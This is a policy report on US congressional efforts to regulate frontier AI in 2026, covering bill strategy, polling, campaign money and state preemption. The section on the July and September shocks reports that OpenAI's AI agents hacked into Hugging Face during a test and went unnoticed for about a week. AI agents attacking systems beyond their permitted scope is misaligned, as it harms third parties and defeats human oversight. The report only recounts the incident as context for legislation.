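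Narrowing a bill also means some members give up things they care about. When the House Science Committee considered a group of AI bills in June, Republicans rejected some Democratic proposals and barred others from consideration. These included proposals on young people's exposure to AI, data centers and community colleges. Rep. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that pressing the barred proposals would have risked "a bill getting thrown out altogether".

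Catastrophic risk may not be the best subject for attracting cosponsors. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, counts 12 cosponsors, including four Republicans, for Hawley's bill to keep AI companions away from minors, but names only Blumenthal for the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Protecting children is a more familiar cause, and senators can point to families who have suffered. Leaving child protection out of a bill avoids some arguments but gives up a popular reason to vote for it.

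Sponsors also try to avoid creating a new regulator. In September the California Democrat Ro Khanna called for a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation, but the main bipartisan bills use existing departments. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, while Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have built on CAISI. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out that CAISI operates without formal authorization from Congress.

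The June draft would have had CAISI license the outside verifiers, according to Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The July bill gives that job to a new under secretary in the same department. Obernolte's separate bill on CAISI would prohibit the center from regulating, making rules or enforcing them, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. Together, the two bills would keep CAISI as a testing body that companies work with voluntarily and place the power to compel companies elsewhere. The committee's 29 to 0 vote for the CAISI bill, reported by Legis1, suggests that members find it easy to support a safety agency that can't make or enforce rules.

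The most visible technique is to have equal numbers of sponsors from each party. The FRONTIER Act began with three Republicans and three Democrats, the same six members who had supported the June draft. Obernolte has a graduate degree in artificial intelligence and chairs the House Republican Policy Committee, which gives the proposal more weight with his party, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stressed that the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and spares startups.

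By contrast, the bill for which Warner sought unanimous consent in September had three Democratic sponsors and no Republican ones, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A Republican cosponsor might not have saved it, since Paul blocked Kennedy's kill-switch bill even though both are Republicans.

Sponsors also present safety as part of American leadership. The clearest example is the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which a bipartisan group led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced in the Senate in December 2024. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. The title tied this safety review to the race with China. The bill died when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

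Houchin used the same approach for the FRONTIER Act, saying that innovation and guardrails are both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". This argument lets Republicans support regulation without seeming to abandon the race with China. But sponsors who use it accept the race as the test of a good law. If an opponent persuades members that a safety rule would slow American companies, the sponsors have already agreed that this counts heavily against the rule.

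### How one draft became eleven bills

The Great American AI Act combined several of these techniques. Its 269 pages covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, teacher training and workforce programs, as well as frontier models. As a single bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena. Much of the material was already familiar to both parties. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that the draft built on legislation from the House Bipartisan AI Task Force, which Obernolte co-chaired and on which Trahan served. Even so, the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

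Obernolte and Trahan published their bill as a discussion draft, so members could support the effort without being bound to the text. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, called it "an encouraging first step" in June and said he wanted to hear from the people it would affect. In July he said he had backed the draft to develop a better bill. Subramanyam still considered the July version imperfect but wanted a bill that could pass this Congress and get the president's signature.

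The two sponsors then divided the draft into 11 bills so that each committee would get the parts in its field. The Science committee approved ten AI bills on June 25, three weeks after the draft came out. (Saxena reports that 11 bills cleared the committee in July, but the committee's announcement lists ten. Saxena may have counted the FRONTIER Act as the eleventh.) At least one of the ten, the NSF AI Education Act of 2025, was older than the draft.

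Democrats had a large part in the committee's work on the ten bills despite being in the minority. Members offered substitute amendments, which replace a bill's whole text, for eight of the bills. Democrats wrote five of these and Republicans three, and all eight passed by voice vote, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. The only amendments that failed in recorded votes were two from Democrats on the education bill.

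But these ten bills were the easy parts, since they would support research and education and direct agencies to write voluntary standards for matters such as documenting models and reporting flaws. Judging by the committee's summaries, none would put a binding safety duty on a frontier developer. Those duties are in the FRONTIER Act, which went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where both Obernolte and Trahan sit.

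Splitting the draft therefore removed a reason for some members to accept safety rules. A member who wanted scholarships or research money might have accepted the rules as part of a single package, but the scholarships were now in a separate bill. Obernolte planned to recombine the parts later. He told Saxena in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and that the parts could become one bill eligible for a floor vote in December. None of the Science committee's bills had reached the floor by then, and in early December the FRONTIER Act was still not close to a vote.

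Obernolte also worked with Lieu on a single AI bill covering many subjects. Several committees would have had to vote on their own sections, and PYMNTS (2026) described the bill as something of a placeholder until the next Congress. Both efforts show that a sponsor can do little about committee jurisdiction. A large bill has to pass through many committees, while a small one may cover too little to interest members who don't already care about safety.

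### The shocks of July and September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, during a test. OpenAI acknowledged its responsibility on July 21. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models before deployment the same day, and the AI Kill Switch Act followed on July 23. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 as well.

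The hack gave sponsors an example to use, but it can't have prompted all of this legislation. The FRONTIER Act came from a draft that was already seven weeks old, and Warner would have had to write a bill in hours. Houchin cited the hack when the FRONTIER Act came out, saying that such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors". Gottheimer and Lawler's Stop Rogue AI Act, announced on September 9, was a more direct response, since they presented the hack as evidence that AI agents can attack without a human noticing.

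The second shock came that same week, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation and warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone within a decade. Members of Congress responded immediately, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. On September 9 Khanna called for a new regulator, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted urgent talks with China on safety. Sanders and Casar had announced their plan to ban superintelligence six days earlier, so it was not a response to Coxon.

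Coxon's warning also helped the Senate talks. Klobuchar said Congress needed "to act now and not wait", and Cruz said on television, "This is scary stuff." On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. But while Cruz was negotiating a bill in response to public alarm, he and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

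On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Hawley and Blumenthal then pressed for a vote on their bill, which was almost a year old. Obernolte and Trahan promoted theirs, and Lieu promoted the kill-switch bill. The company leaders spoke only days after Coxon, so it's impossible to tell which event helped any one proposal more.

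Ten rank-and-file House members, three Republicans and seven Democrats, also asked House leaders in a September 15 letter to take up AI legislation immediately, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They pointed out that OpenAI hadn't known about the Hugging Face hack for roughly a week, and argued that Congress couldn't rely on companies to choose which incidents to report. The next day, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess and vote on AI safeguards. Johnson instead canceled the September 17 votes, so the recess began a day early and lasted until after the election.

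The company leaders' appeal also hardened the opposition. On September 14, Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. Johnson said Congress shouldn't smother innovation.

### New caucuses and a disputed committee

A congressional caucus is a voluntary group of members with a common interest. It can help members find cosponsors, but it can't hold a markup or send a bill to the floor. Two groups focused on AI formed after the September warnings. The Innovators Caucus, which Subramanyam founded with Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, focuses on small AI businesses. Solender reports that it wants to start work on a federal framework and give small companies a say in it.

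The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is more directly concerned with catastrophic risk. Its chairs are Moran, the Texas Republican behind the kill-switch bill, and the Democrats Don Beyer and George Whitesides. They announced it on November 19 in Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). The caucus plans to develop its own proposals and endorse existing bipartisan bills. After a serious AI incident, it would bring in developers, experts and officials to brief members. It also offers a role to members who aren't on the committees that handle AI bills.

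Besides the three chairs, the caucus has 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers that number notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Three of the seven represent Utah. With Moran, the caucus has eight Republicans, far fewer than House Democrats would need to override a veto. Its members also disagree on a remedy. Casar wants to ban superintelligence, while Obernolte wants rules that won't undermine innovation.

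Some members want a select committee, a panel that a chamber creates for a particular subject. Lieu and the Illinois Democrat Bill Foster discussed one with Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, in early September, and the Arizona Democrat Ruben Gallego proposed a similar panel in the Senate. After the election, Hickenlooper urged both candidates for Senate Democratic leader to support the idea. One of them, Van Hollen, backed a joint committee because AI "covers so many different areas", according to WFTV. Lau and colleagues report that Van Hollen lost to Schumer, who hasn't taken a position.

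The case for a select committee rests on the same jurisdiction problem that led Obernolte and Trahan to split their draft. Some committee leaders in both parties are reluctant to support one. Cruz opposes the idea. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, wants to see the details first, and Sanders, who is expected to chair the health and labor committee, did not immediately endorse the plan.

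A select committee would help most if the chamber let it write legislation. If it could only hold hearings and publish recommendations, its ideas would still have to go through the existing committees. Congress has already tried that approach with the House task force and Schumer's forums, which gave members a better understanding of AI but didn't lead to a law on frontier models.

### Do crises produce bipartisan laws?

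Solender argues that cooperation between the parties now revives mostly in crises. The article's examples come from the Congress of 2021 and 2022, which followed the January 6 attack on the Capitol and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Members of both parties voted for that Congress's $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, its $280 billion law on semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades.

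The examples support the claim less well than they seem to. Both parties had wanted to spend more on infrastructure long before the pandemic. The semiconductor law is more closely connected to the pandemic, which had exposed how much American manufacturers depended on foreign chips. The gun law followed a crisis most closely, but that crisis was a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, about a month earlier, rather than the pandemic. If it was the first major gun law in decades, Congress must have passed no such law after many earlier shootings, so a law may still be unlikely to pass after a crisis, even if the crisis improves its chances.

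Two of the three laws also mainly spent money, which gave members benefits to show their districts. A frontier safety bill would impose duties on a few powerful companies and bring most districts no visible benefit. Competition with China helped pass the semiconductor law, but opponents of AI regulation cite that competition as a reason to do nothing. President Biden supported all three laws. Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, according to Reuters.

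The events after the September warnings fit a weaker version of Solender's claim. Members of both parties quickly signed letters, announced bills and formed groups, which they could do without anyone's permission. Passing a law required Johnson to schedule a vote and the Senate negotiators to agree on a text, and the alarm led to neither. On September 10, Gold reported that a Senate bill might be a week away. By September 29, Everett and Gold reported that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce one before the election.

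Congress also had little time to act in September, with one week of work left in the House before the midterms and about three in the Senate. The semiconductor law took more than a year to get from its first Senate vote to the president's desk, so the failure to pass an AI bill in a few weeks is weak evidence about whether one could pass in 2027.

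## Voters, advocacy groups, campaign money and AI companies

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast and that the government has done too little to regulate it. Their answers are more evenly split when a question mentions falling behind China. The largest campaign network opposed to strict AI rules has included China in its arguments since it launched in 2025. A rival network that wants stricter rules outspent it in the 2026 elections. AI companies, their executives and their investors supplied much of the money for both networks.

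### Polls on AI in general

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, about two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. The share who said "too fast" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so Republicans may be close to evenly divided.

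In a poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, and Republicans were more likely to say so than Democrats. Respondents rated each goal separately and could rate both highly, so the answers roughly rank people's concerns but don't show what they would give up for either one.

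Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI, while 23% trust Democrats more and 21% trust Republicans more.

Other surveys found large majorities for regulation in principle. In late September, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, think the government has done too little. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May, 80% ranked protecting the public interest above promoting innovation, including 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But hardly anyone opposes protecting the public, and the choice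 didn't specify how much innovation would be lost.

Advocacy groups' polls need more caution. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned a survey of 750 Republican voters in May. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 71% said the law should require independent security testing for the most advanced systems. Respondents had already answered one question about terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI, and two that presented testing or safeguards as President Trump's own ideas. Another question asked whether the government should review AI models as it reviews new medicines or approve them before release. 91% chose one of these two kinds of regulation, which is unsurprising because the only other option was "neither". The poll suggests that Republican voters will accept testing when they associate it with Trump and national security.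 It doesn't show how they would respond to a Democrat's bill or to a warning about China.

### What happens when the question mentions China

Surveys that ask only about American leadership in AI find that people value it, but the size of the majority depends on the scale. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate its importance from 0 to 10. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports as its headline finding that 72% rated it 6 or higher. That is a generous definition of "crucial", since 6 is one step above the midpoint, though 37% did rate it 10.

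The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), and 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Among Republicans, 54% said so, compared with 34% of Democrats. The gap by age was wider, at 56% of people 65 and older and 26% of those under 30. The argument that rules would let China catch up assumes that the United States is ahead, but only 12% of Americans think it is more advanced in AI, while 36% think China is.

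Questions that force a choice between safety and speed are more useful for judging the bills. Gallup asked one in 2025, without mentioning China. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. The rest were unsure.

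Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. Eight in ten favored a careful approach to AI development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. As Fox describes the choice, competition with China was a reason for speed, but voters could choose caution without accepting that the US would lose its lead.

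In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would want stricter AI rules even if that might mean giving up the lead to China. A majority did, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less favorable than other voters, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 survey, published in *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 62% favored strict rules even if they slowed innovation, and 65% supported trying to preserve the American lead over China, so many people wanted both.

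A Politico poll in September 2026 had a much closer result. It found that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

The results probably differ partly because Change Research asked about stricter rules and Politico asked about slowing down. A voter can support outside audits, expect them to delay a company by a few weeks at most, and still oppose a pause. The Change Research question is closer to the FRONTIER Act's reports and reviews, while the Politico question is closer to the pause that Sanders and Casar want. The polls also had different samples and took place five months apart, so wording may not explain the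 whole gap.

An older survey better isolates the effect of mentioning China, because pollsters put the same question to the same people before and after asking them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%, so two-thirds still did not choose that option. America's New Majority Project describes the change as a 14% increase. If that means percentage points, support started at 19%. Respondents heard only one side's argument between the two questions, and a reminder about AI-designed weapons might have moved them the other way.

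In mid-September, CBS News and YouGov found a similar mix of views among 2,051 adults. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI, but more wanted to slow it down, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Taken literally, those wishes are compatible only if China also slows down or is far enough behind. Legislators on either side of the argument can therefore cite a reputable poll, but none of these surveys found a majority for giving up safety rules to beat China.

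### The coalition letter of September 16

While Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were still negotiating their bill, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders of both parties. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they argued that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and that AI companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

The letter's signatories included AI safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the government reform group Common Cause also signed. The Institute for Family Studies, which researches marriage and family life, was one of the few conservative signatories. Most of the groups from outside AI safety were consumer, reform or progressive organizations, so the letter would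 probably have given a Republican senator less political cover than Hawley's support did.

The groups set out three demands as a minimum:

- The government, and not AI companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent audits should be mandatory, with more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or to the public.
- Congress should set a federal floor, a national minimum that leaves states free to require more.

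The FRONTIER Act's July text would only partly provide for standards and audits, because companies would choose their own danger thresholds and could release a model before an auditor had seen it. Members of Congress still disagree over minimum federal standards.

Outside groups made new proposals after the election. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for mandatory incident reports, government authority to halt models with catastrophic risks, and liability rules, according to Lau and colleagues. In early December, a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, with a budget of at least $1 million. The Associated Press reported that the group modeled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a halt would give Congress time to write a good law. His group's demand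 goes far beyond the September letter, whose signatories asked for standards and audits but not a halt.

### Two campaign networks

Most of the campaign money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025 with backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2025) reported that the group said at its launch it would oppose policies that stifle innovation or "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It supports national rules over separate state ones. In the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, described the goal as a framework that creates American jobs and wins the race against China.

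The network has an affiliate for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors. Spending totals for the super PACs may therefore understate how much the network spent on persuasion.

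The network's first two candidate ads, in December 2025, made different arguments to different voters. One supported Chris Gober in a Republican House primary in Texas. It praised him for supporting technology investment in Texas "so we can defeat China", according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) noted that the ad didn't mention AI. The other ad attacked Alex Bores, a Democrat who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, the state law on frontier AI, and warned that he would empower bureaucrats, "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. Using China to appeal to Republicans fits Pew's finding that they care more about American leadership in AI.

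Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded the rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want stricter rules. Its main organization, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). A spokesman said in The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* that the subject was too important "to let a few billionaires decide", though the group itself relies heavily on one corporate donor. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, which signed the September letter, would prefer that neither network existed but was glad that some of the money supported regulation.

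Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates had won, with two races still uncalled. Its higher win rate is weak evidence that it persuaded voters, because many of the candidates it supported were in safe seats.

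The amounts for individual races come from *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), NDTV Profit, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

| Candidate and race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democratic House primary, New York | Public First, $15 million for; Leading the Future, $8 million against | Lost |
| Darline Graham, Republican, Senate, South Carolina | Leading the Future and a linked committee, $4.1 million to $4.8 million for, depending on the count | Lost |
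| Scott Wiener, Democrat, House, California | Public First, $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener | Won |
| Byron Donalds, Republican, governor of Florida | Leading the Future, more than $2 million for | Won |
| Valerie Foushee, Democratic House primary, North Carolina | Public First, more than $1.6 million for | Won |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, House, Florida | Leading the Future, more than $300,000 for, in the primaries | Won |

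Both networks concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and many candidates are little known. By late October they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS summarizes. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against two candidates who lost, a Montana Republican and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, whom Think Big had endorsed.

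Leading the Future lost some of its support because of the Bores race. NDTV Profit reported that Brockman had given $25 million in 2026 but backed out of giving the same amount again after many OpenAI employees objected. In October, Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again.

### What the companies ask for

OpenAI's position is more mixed than its president's donations suggest. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported Dario Amodei's September call for slower development. That month, Altman also joined the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing an accord with Trump, the Associated Press reported. The accord left open the possibility of future regulation but relied on voluntary measures, including internal and external safety audits. These audits could resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but the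 government couldn't fine a company for refusing one. So OpenAI's leaders can support more oversight in general while Brockman pays for a campaign against many of the politicians who want to require it.

The Los Angeles Times reported that Meta planned to spend mainly on state politics, with $45 million for its American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for a California committee. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, donate to federal candidates of both parties through their own committees.

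Anthropic has gone furthest in asking for legislation, though safety advocates did not like the bill it wrote. On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described the response in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and three provisions account for much of the difference:

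- Outside evaluators would not need a license, unlike the FRONTIER Act's verifiers.
- The government would have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent before it could block a model.
- The draft would override some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

There is a reasonable case for going to court first, since an official could otherwise shut down a company's main product on weak evidence or for political reasons. Anthropic may feel that danger more keenly after the administration restricted its models in June. But a model could spread or do damage while a judge studied the evidence. The case for unlicensed evaluators is weaker, because licensing is one of the few ways the government can counter the influence a company has over an evaluator it chooses and pays.

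In November Amodei published a more demanding outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, government power to block risky training, and a waiting period between some models. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

Employees at AI companies pressed for government action before their chief executives did. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on July 28, more than 1,100 of them asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI. Critics who warn about China have a purely American slowdown in mind, so their objection has less force against this proposal, although the proposal would depend on China's cooperation.

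### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, applied the term to Amodei's November plan. People who make this charge usually argue that rich companies gain from rules that appear to burden everyone, because they can afford lawyers, auditors and delays that would ruin a smaller competitor. A slowdown could also help today's leaders keep their customers, since nobody would overtake them.

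The size thresholds in the FRONTIER Act address part of the charge. A startup would be exempt from outside audits and verification, while the companies asking for regulation would have the heaviest duties. A challenger that has spent enough on AI to need an auditor is unlikely to fail because of the cost of an audit. This defense doesn't apply to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which has no revenue test, and it does little to rebut the point about a slowdown.

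The complaints about Anthropic's draft also fit poorly with the idea that the company wants to burden its rivals with rules, since that aim would call for a stricter bill than the one before Congress. But weak rules can also be a form of regulatory capture. If a company can choose an unlicensed evaluator and escape some state laws, it gains the reputation of a regulated business while accepting few constraints. The September coalition addressed this danger in its first demand, that the government set the standards.

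Opponents of regulation also have commercial interests. Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions of dollars in AI startups, according to the Los Angeles Times, and could gain from lighter rules. Each side's motives are a reason to read its proposals closely, but they don't determine whether a particular audit or emergency power would make a catastrophe less likely.

### Did AI change votes?

Exit polls are the strongest evidence that AI mattered in November. One found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. NBC's exit poll also found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reported.

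But "AI and data centers" combines two subjects, so a voter angry about electricity bills or a nearby construction site could give the same answer as one worried about extinction. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters but not their most important issue. Most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having a new data center in their area, but these voters still predominantly chose Republican candidates, so for many of them the issue was important but did not change their vote.

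A simpler explanation for the Democratic victory is the economy and Trump. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on the president, and in its exit polls, voters who thought the economy was bad supported Democrats for the House. Miller and colleagues call the result a repudiation of Silicon Valley's biggest donors, but also point to strong national headwinds. Graham, a Republican, lost in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points, despite several million dollars from AI investors, but this doesn't show that the money hurt the campaign.

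The effect of the spending is just as hard to determine in the Bores race. Leading the Future helped defeat one of the country's best-known supporters of AI regulation, but Public First spent almost twice as much and lost. Bores might have lost even if neither network had spent anything. To measure the effect, researchers would need polls from before and after the ads ran, or comparable districts where neither network spent money.

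A network's support also doesn't reliably predict what a politician will do. Donalds publicly supported state AI regulation that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Think Big also endorsed Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, and Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews of powerful models. But The New Republic reported in September that neither had received money from Think Big.

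The larger effect may be on what members of Congress believe about voters. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser now at the progressive group Groundwork Collective, expects members to fear opposing public opinion more than they fear the industry's ads. Democrats who won after campaigning against technology companies have reason to agree. But Hunt pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, which means 41 senators could stop a bill even if most voters wanted it.

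## Where agreement breaks down: state laws, the power to stop a model, and the president

Although the public supports regulation, the bills' sponsors disagree about whether states may demand more of AI developers than Congress does, who may order a company to stop using a dangerous model, and how much evidence such an order needs. President Trump makes agreement harder because he wants Congress to override state AI laws but has shown little interest in the federal duties that Democrats want in return.

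### What each side gives and gets

Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, is the main thing AI companies and their Republican allies want from Congress. In the usual bargain, they would accept some federal duties in exchange for Democrats giving up some state rules. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recounts that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption before he persuaded Trahan. Trahan wrote that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her.

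The case for a single standard is stronger for frontier models than for most products. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest state can set the rule for people who have no vote there. The harm from a catastrophe would also cross state lines. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

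The industry's evidence about costs is less convincing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but very few states regulate frontier safety. At a debate on December 1, the group's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of states that require age checks but restrict the personal data needed for them. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't solve that problem, because it would leave state age-verification laws in place.

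Opponents of preemption reply that states have acted while Congress hasn't. If a federal law capped what states could require, raising the cap would take another act of Congress and probably another 60 votes in the Senate. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Courts would then set aside a state rule only if it directly conflicted with the federal one.

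### The state laws at stake

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' November 2026 report *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require yearly independent audits, which no state had required before, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

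The FRONTIER Act's July text is stricter than these laws in most respects. It has New York's 72-hour deadline and Illinois's yearly audits, and it adds licensed verifiers and the emergency order. States would mainly lose the freedom to respond to later dangers.

They might also lose some protection in the short term. The bill's section on state laws would take effect immediately, but companies would have a year to publish their federal risk plans. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, California could no longer enforce its framework requirement, but the federal one wouldn't apply until March 2028. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, praised the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

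California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they fall outside the subjects the bill bars states from regulating. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent protections, although the June draft included them.

### From a ten-year moratorium to a federal floor

The moratorium that Cruz championed in 2025 would have blocked state AI laws for ten years and put no federal safety rules in their place. State attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. The margin overstates the opposition, because the moratorium had more than one supporter in the Senate, most of whom must have given up on it before the vote.

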